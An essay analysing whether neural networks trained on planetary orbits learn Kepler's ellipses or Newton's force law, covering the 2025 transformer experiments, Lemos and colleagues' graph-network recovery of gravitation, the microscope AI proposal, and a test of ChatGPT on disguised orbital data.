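Calling the 2025 network "Kepler-level" could mean that it predicts orbits as accurately as Kepler did, or that it represents them as ellipses, as he did. Vafa and colleagues use the comparison in the first sense, because the network predicts orbits in unfamiliar solar systems. Liu and colleagues mean the second when they call a network Keplerian because it represents the whole ellipse.

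The first claim is less secure than it sounds. The planetary positions Kepler calculated were sometimes off by about 8 minutes of arc, a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. If the network's published errors refer to positions divided by 50 AU, its typical error one step ahead is 0.007 AU. Seen from the star, that is about 16 minutes of arc for a planet at Mars's distance and 2.5 at Saturn's. After 100 steps, the typical error is 0.3 AU, or almost 2 degrees at Saturn's distance. Kepler, by contrast, correctly predicted that Mercury would pass in front of the Sun in 1631, a year after his death.

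The comparison is rough because Kepler's figure is for large errors seen from the Earth, while the network's is for typical errors seen from the star. Kepler also had decades of observations of a single solar system. Even so, the network's $R^2$ of more than 0.9999 does not by itself show that it is as accurate as Kepler was.

Accurate predictions are also poor evidence of the geometry used to make them. Newton knew seven methods of calculating planetary orbits. All seven used ellipses and were about equally accurate, but only Kepler's and that of the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks used the area law. The rest used other geometric constructions to place the planet on its ellipse, such as measuring its angle from a point near the empty focus.

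Kepler also found an accurate method with the wrong geometry. His "vicarious hypothesis" put Mars on a circle and matched its observed longitudes to within 2 minutes of arc. When he brought in the latitudes, which measure how far Mars appears above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit, he got a discrepancy of 8 minutes. He trusted Tycho's observations too much to ignore it, and gave up the hypothesis. The force experiments are a similar check, because they test a successful predictor on something it wasn't built to predict.

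It is not known whether the 2025 network has learned Kepler's geometry, because Liu and colleagues looked for ellipses only in their own networks. A test for the third law could start with a system in which the inner planet is fast and the outer planet has barely moved, then replace the inner planet's path with an orbit of the same size but half the period. The star must then be four times as heavy, so a network that uses the third law should predict a more sharply curved path for the outer planet.

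### Which differences excuse the network

Several differences between Newton's situation and the network's make its failure to learn the force law less informative. Newton could work from Kepler's written laws, while what the network learned about orbits is spread over 109 million parameters. Even if those parameters encode a perfect ellipse, fine-tuning adjusts them to fit examples and does not derive a force law from the ellipse. The network was also trained on only one kind of phenomenon, without the laws of motion or Huygens's formula for circular motion.

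The step from Kepler's orbits to Newton's force law is also a large one for a single learner. Sixty-eight years passed between Kepler's third law and the *Principia*, and Kepler never found the inverse-square force. Without examples of the correct force, he would have drawn the force on a planet partly along its direction of motion. A network could likewise learn everything Kepler knew about orbits and still get the force wrong.

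The network's data were less precise than Kepler's but more plentiful and more direct. Seen from the star, one bin at the distance of Mars is 32 minutes of arc wide, four times the discrepancy that led Kepler to abandon the vicarious hypothesis. However, long records average out much of the rounding, and the network had 10 million solar systems, while Kepler checked that hypothesis against twelve observations of Mars. The network also received the positions of planet and star directly, whereas Kepler had to work them out from a moving Earth.

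The strongest argument against the network is that its force labels gave it the correct forces at several points of an orbit, so it only had to continue the pattern. Newton had to infer forces from motions, without being given the correct force at even one point. In the arrow experiment, Kepler could have continued the pattern without knowing any of Newton's physics.

Knowing Kepler's laws but not Newton's would therefore not explain the network's failure on force arrows. The experiment on force magnitudes comes closer to Newton's problem because it involves stars and planets of different mass. But a few strong forces dominated the training in that experiment, so the strange formulas it produced are weak evidence of how far the network progressed from Kepler's laws toward Newton's.

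## What the result implies for reading science out of predictors

The 2025 experiment bears on a proposal for doing science with neural networks, which some call microscope AI. Researchers would train a network on a large body of data to predict some part of the world, inspect it with interpretability tools to see what it had learned, and use those insights to decide what to do. The network itself would never act. The original statement of the proposal is a post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks. He confirmed the post's summary in a comment and credited Nick Cammarata with the name microscope AI.

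*Chris Olah's views on AI safety* illustrates the idea with Google Translate. People normally use it to translate text, but with a microscope they could learn the linguistic knowledge implicit in its parameters. This appeals for AI safety because people could learn from a powerful system without giving it any power to act. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with systems that act.

Applied to orbits, the proposal means reading the law of gravitation out of a network that predicts planets. The post doesn't spell out an argument that this would work, but anyone who expects it to relies on something like the following premises:

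- Accurate prediction requires the underlying law.
- A network that predicts accurately therefore contains the law.
- The available tools can recover the law from the network.
- Researchers will recognise the law when they see it.

### Prediction without the law

A model can predict the orbital data accurately without learning the force law. Every simulated planet follows an ellipse, so fitting ellipses is enough. Any dataset that covers only one kind of case could allow a similar shortcut, and scientists who don't yet know the law may be unable to tell whether it does.

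Without that premise, accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network contains the law. Some of the orbital networks do encode the force, roughly in Internò and colleagues' work and almost exactly in Liu and colleagues' two-position networks. But both groups had to look for it, and neither has shown that the networks use it to predict.

### The Rashomon effect

Vafa and colleagues relate their method to the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models that predict about equally well. They cite a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, who named it after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Suppose a doctor wants to predict an illness from five of 30 measurements taken from each patient. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five. If a few hundred of the resulting formulas are about equally accurate, the doctor has little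 reason to believe that any one of them identifies the measurements that matter.

Data from more patients might eventually single out one formula, but data from more orbits of lone planets never will, because Kepler's and Newton's methods give identical predictions. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same orbits, and their choice of context length determined whether it encoded mainly the ellipse or mainly the force. A scientist who had only the long-context network might conclude that a planet's motion depends on its entire past, while one who had only the short-context network might conclude that the recent past is enough.

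Some structure inside a network has no counterpart in nature. In the embeddings of the 2025 network, a circular orbit breaks up into four clouds. This is easy to recognize as an artifact because everyone knows what a circle looks like, but in a less familiar subject, researchers might well mistake four clusters for four natural kinds.

### How Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law

Lemos and colleagues did extract the law of gravitation from a network. They trained it on 30 years of solar system data from HORIZONS, a NASA online service, and kept the next three years for validation. The data are positions at half-hour intervals, calculated by fitting equations of motion to observations, although Lemos and colleagues describe them as real observations. The data therefore already follow a very accurate theory of gravity and are much cleaner than telescope measurements.

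Their model is a graph network. It treats each body as a node and joins every pair, which gives 465 pairs for 31 bodies. A small neural network $\mathbf{f}$ computes the interaction within each pair, and the rest is fixed arithmetic:

$$\mathbf{a}_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{f}(v_i, v_j, \mathbf{r}_j - \mathbf{r}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the acceleration of body $i$, $\mathbf{r}_i$ its position, and $v_i$ the adjustable number that plays the role of its mass. Nearly every part of this design supplies some physics:

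| Design choice | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| The training targets are accelerations | Acceleration is the quantity to explain |
| The interactions of all pairs add up | Forces act between pairs and combine by addition |
| The interaction on one body is the negative of that on the other | Newton's third law |
| Each body's total is divided by its own number | Newton's second law, with a constant mass |
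| The input contains only the arrow between two bodies | The law is the same everywhere |
| Training rotates the whole system at random | The law is the same in every direction |

The researchers only had to find how the interaction depends on the two masses and the distance, and they also knew where to look. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), a forerunner, points out that the part of a graph network that computes messages between nodes corresponds to force, and the part that pools the messages corresponds to adding forces, whereas no part of the 2025 transformer has to contain a force.

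A few strong forces dominated the training on the 2025 force magnitudes. Lemos and colleagues also avoided this problem by measuring each error relative to the true acceleration, so that weakly accelerated bodies counted as much as the others, and by giving the network the logarithm of the distance.

They then ran PySR on 500 of the learned interactions. The search could add, subtract, multiply and divide, but had no sine, cosine or exponential, so it could not have returned formulas like the strange ones from 2025. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the highest score went to

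$$\mathbf{F} = -\,G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf{r}$$

with a value of $G$ close to the true one. The network's accelerations were not perfect. Their squared relative error was around 0.2 percent, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 percent, and the orbits calculated from them drifted off course after several months. The formula's orbits were more accurate. PySR's preference for short formulas had evidently removed some of the network's errors.

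The masses came out less precisely. Their average error was 9.1 percent, falling to 1.6 percent when the team put the formula into the model and fitted the masses again. These percentages may refer to the logarithms of the masses, which the paper plots. In that case, the typical error for a moon of $10^{-8}$ solar masses would be a factor of about 5 before refitting and 1.3 after. The estimates were worst for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Nereid, because the data contain almost no information about their masses.

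Lemos and colleagues write that discovering a theory always requires some assumptions, and that theirs, particularly Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, made their result possible. Their network therefore started with much of what separated Newton from Kepler. Vafa and colleagues accept the result and consider building physics into transformers a promising way to improve them.

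Such assumptions could be wrong for an unknown law. If three particles interact in a way that is not the sum of forces between pairs, a model of this design can't represent the interaction exactly. The researchers might notice, because the model should then predict badly. They couldn't detect a missing force this way in the 2025 transformer, because it predicts well whether or not it contains one.

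### Looking for a law nobody knows

Fine-tuning a network to predict forces requires examples of the true force, which Vafa and colleagues calculated from Newton's law. Fitting a linear probe for force also requires such examples, so neither method could have discovered the law. Liu and colleagues list this among their study's limitations and add that their networks encode the force but don't output Newton's equations. They suggest using a second network or symbolic regression to search the activations for simple relationships that aren't specified in advance.

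The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, because it compares a network with a world model that someone has to specify. If the network fails, the probe doesn't show what the network learned instead. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this and call for methods that automatically construct the network's implicit world model.

Even a correct quantity may be hard to recognise. Suppose an unsupervised search of the 2025 network found one number per solar system that helps predict the orbits of all its planets. That number might be $a^3/T^2$, but nothing in the network would label it as the star's mass. According to evhub, Olah hoped that networks' concepts would get clearer as the networks improved, up to about human level. Beyond that, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

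Daniel Filan, in a later review of the post, objected that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to recover. Humans have many simple concepts that neuroscientists can't read off the brain's wiring. He added that players of the board game go had learned a lot from the moves and winning probabilities of strong go programs, but as far as he knew, nobody had yet gained new go knowledge by looking inside one.

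Cosmology offers a more encouraging case. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes how researchers trained a graph network on a detailed simulation of dark matter and ran symbolic regression on its parts. This produced a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby structures. The researchers had no known formula to compare it with, so they had to judge it by its predictions. The formula is closer to one of Kepler's laws than to Newton's, since it describes a regularity in a simulation whose basic physics the programmers already knew.

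### Checks that need no known answer

A researcher can test an extracted formula without knowing the true law by repeating the extraction on different samples. If the formula describes a general law, the results should agree. The five force formulas of 2025 would have failed this test, while the oracle's would have passed. Because the five disagree, none of them should have been taken for the law.

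The comparison should cover what the formulas predict as well as how they look. Two formulas that look different can give the same values over the range of the data, and a small change in a constant can greatly change the predictions if the formula oscillates quickly.

Agreement alone is weak evidence that a formula is right. For example, the predictions of two of the language models led to the same formula, even though it leaves out the star's mass and the distance. Both models had worked on the same five solar systems, and samples from the same source all miss whatever that source leaves out. A harder test would also vary the network's random starting weights, its design, and the kind of system it learns from. Lemos and colleagues trained their model from ten random starts and used the spread of the masses as a rough guide to their uncertainty, but they caution that it is not a true estimate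 of the error.

A further check is to put the formula to work. Lemos and colleagues used theirs to calculate orbits over the three validation years. The same check would have exposed at least three of the 2025 formulas, in which the force on a planet doesn't depend on its distance from the star. For a nearly circular orbit, a constant force corresponds to an exponent of 0 in Newton's formula for turning orbits. The angle between one closest approach and the next would then be

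$$\varphi = \frac{360}{\sqrt{0 + 3}} \approx 208 \text{ degrees}$$

The planets in the data come closest to their star at the same place every time, so the angle between one closest approach and the next should be 360 degrees. This check uses the laws of motion but not the law of gravitation, so someone still searching for that law could have used it.

### Whether an ellipse would count as a finding

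If a scientist who had never heard of Kepler read the size, shape and direction of an ellipse out of a long-context network, they could reasonably call it a discovery. Historians count Kepler's laws as a discovery even though they contain no force law, and it would be odd to hold a network to a higher standard. Liu and colleagues generated their orbits by solving the equation of motion, so nobody programmed the ellipses in. The ellipse could also help the scientist find the force law, since a perihelion that stays in the same direction was part of Newton's evidence that the force falls with the square of the distance.

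Liu and colleagues regard accurate prediction as necessary but not sufficient for scientific understanding, which they say requires capturing the mechanism that generates the data. Newton's law also continues to hold when heavy planets pull on one another, whereas ellipses no longer describe the orbits.

The practical objection seems stronger to me. The team fitted its probes to the true values of the ellipse's axes, which it could calculate only because it already had ellipses in mind. The probes output numbers such as $a$ and $b$, but they don't identify the path as an ellipse. Anyone could see the curve without a network by plotting the 100 positions. An ellipse would be a finding if an open-ended search of the activations produced its equation, but the published probes only confirm that the network encodes a regularity the researchers already knew.

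### The claim that AI is not ready for discovery

The Algorithmic Bridge concludes in its headline that AI models "are not ready to make scientific discoveries", and its text calls them "inherently ill-equipped" to learn a robust set of laws because the force formulas differed between samples. This goes well beyond the evidence, since one fine-tuned network and an unstable formula search explain the differences just as well. The networks that encode the force almost exactly are also transformers, so nothing inherent in the architecture prevents a model from encoding it.

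The article also misdescribes two of the results. It reports that the language models predicted the orbits accurately before producing strange forces, but Vafa and colleagues gave the models the complete orbits and asked only for the missing force values. It claims that the small transformer's predictions fail on solar systems it has not seen. Its force predictions do fail on those systems, but its position predictions were accurate.

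The same article is more careful elsewhere. It says that the result is not a defeat for the largest language models, which are about ten thousand times larger than the transformer, and concludes only that they are insufficient as they stand. Its suggestion that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is more like Kepler than Newton is a guess that neither the article nor the orbital experiment tests.

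The article also cites a 2011 remark by the linguist Noam Chomsky. He said that statistical analysis of enough video of the view from his office window could predict what happens next better than any physicist. His point was that this would not be physics. The orbital experiment supports him to the extent that a good predictor may be of little help with a question about forces. AI could still make discoveries, because a system can also propose hypotheses, calculate their consequences and compare them with data, and the experiment with the small transformer tested none of these abilities.

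### Asking for a theory in words

A language model can write down a theory, so nobody has to find it among the model's activations, and people can check it against the data as they would a human proposal. But language models are trained on text about Kepler and Newton, so a correct answer might just be recall.

Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, tried to get around this by disguising the data. He simulated 30 years of motion for two planets with orbits similar to those of Earth and Mars, and recorded where the sun, the outer planet and a pole star appeared in the inner planet's sky. This gave about 15,000 observations, rounded to a thousandth of a degree. He removed the labels and gave the file to ChatGPT Pro as measurements from a "nanocircuit", with the hint that the underlying model was extremely simple and almost geometrical. He hoped it would find the ellipses.

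The model worked for 67 minutes. Summaries of its reasoning show that it tried circles first, then added more oscillations, and at one point considered the sum of two circular motions, which amounts to a planetary system with the sun at the centre. Panchekha therefore calls its insight "Copernican, but not Keplerian". This is a generous reading of the final report, which hardly mentions the outer planet and describes the data as a rotating ray with a "breathing" orbit. When Panchekha told the model that the answer was two ellipses seen through a spherical transformation, it spent another 41 minutes on the data and largely agreed, but reported that it couldn't recover the transformation.

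The data were precise enough to reveal the ellipses. A circle whose diameter equals the long axis of Mars's orbit misses the true path by up to 0.0066 AU. Seen side-on from 1 AU away, that gap is about 0.4 degrees, hundreds of times the rounding error. But Panchekha concedes that hiding the spherical nature of the angles may have made the task too hard. The cover story may also have misled the model. The test is also a single run of one model, whose version he doesn't give, so it is weak, anecdotal evidence about language models in general.

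Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues on theoretical grounds that language models can't make the largest discoveries, in a position paper summarised in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. He accepts that they can find patterns and derive consequences, but denies that they can invent a cause for which no words exist yet. AI models typically learn by reducing an error, he says, and Einstein had almost no error to reduce. Newton's theory fitted nearly everything, and astronomers blamed the small anomaly in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet. A network that already fits every ellipse also has almost no error left to reduce.

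But Zahavy's argument doesn't explain Panchekha's result. Kepler did have an error to work with, because a circle missed the observed positions of Mars by 8 minutes of arc. The model had much more precise data, and finding an ellipse in them is the kind of pattern-finding that Zahavy thinks models can do. Repeating the test with coordinates in a plane instead of angles in the sky would show whether the ellipses or the spherical geometry caused the failure.
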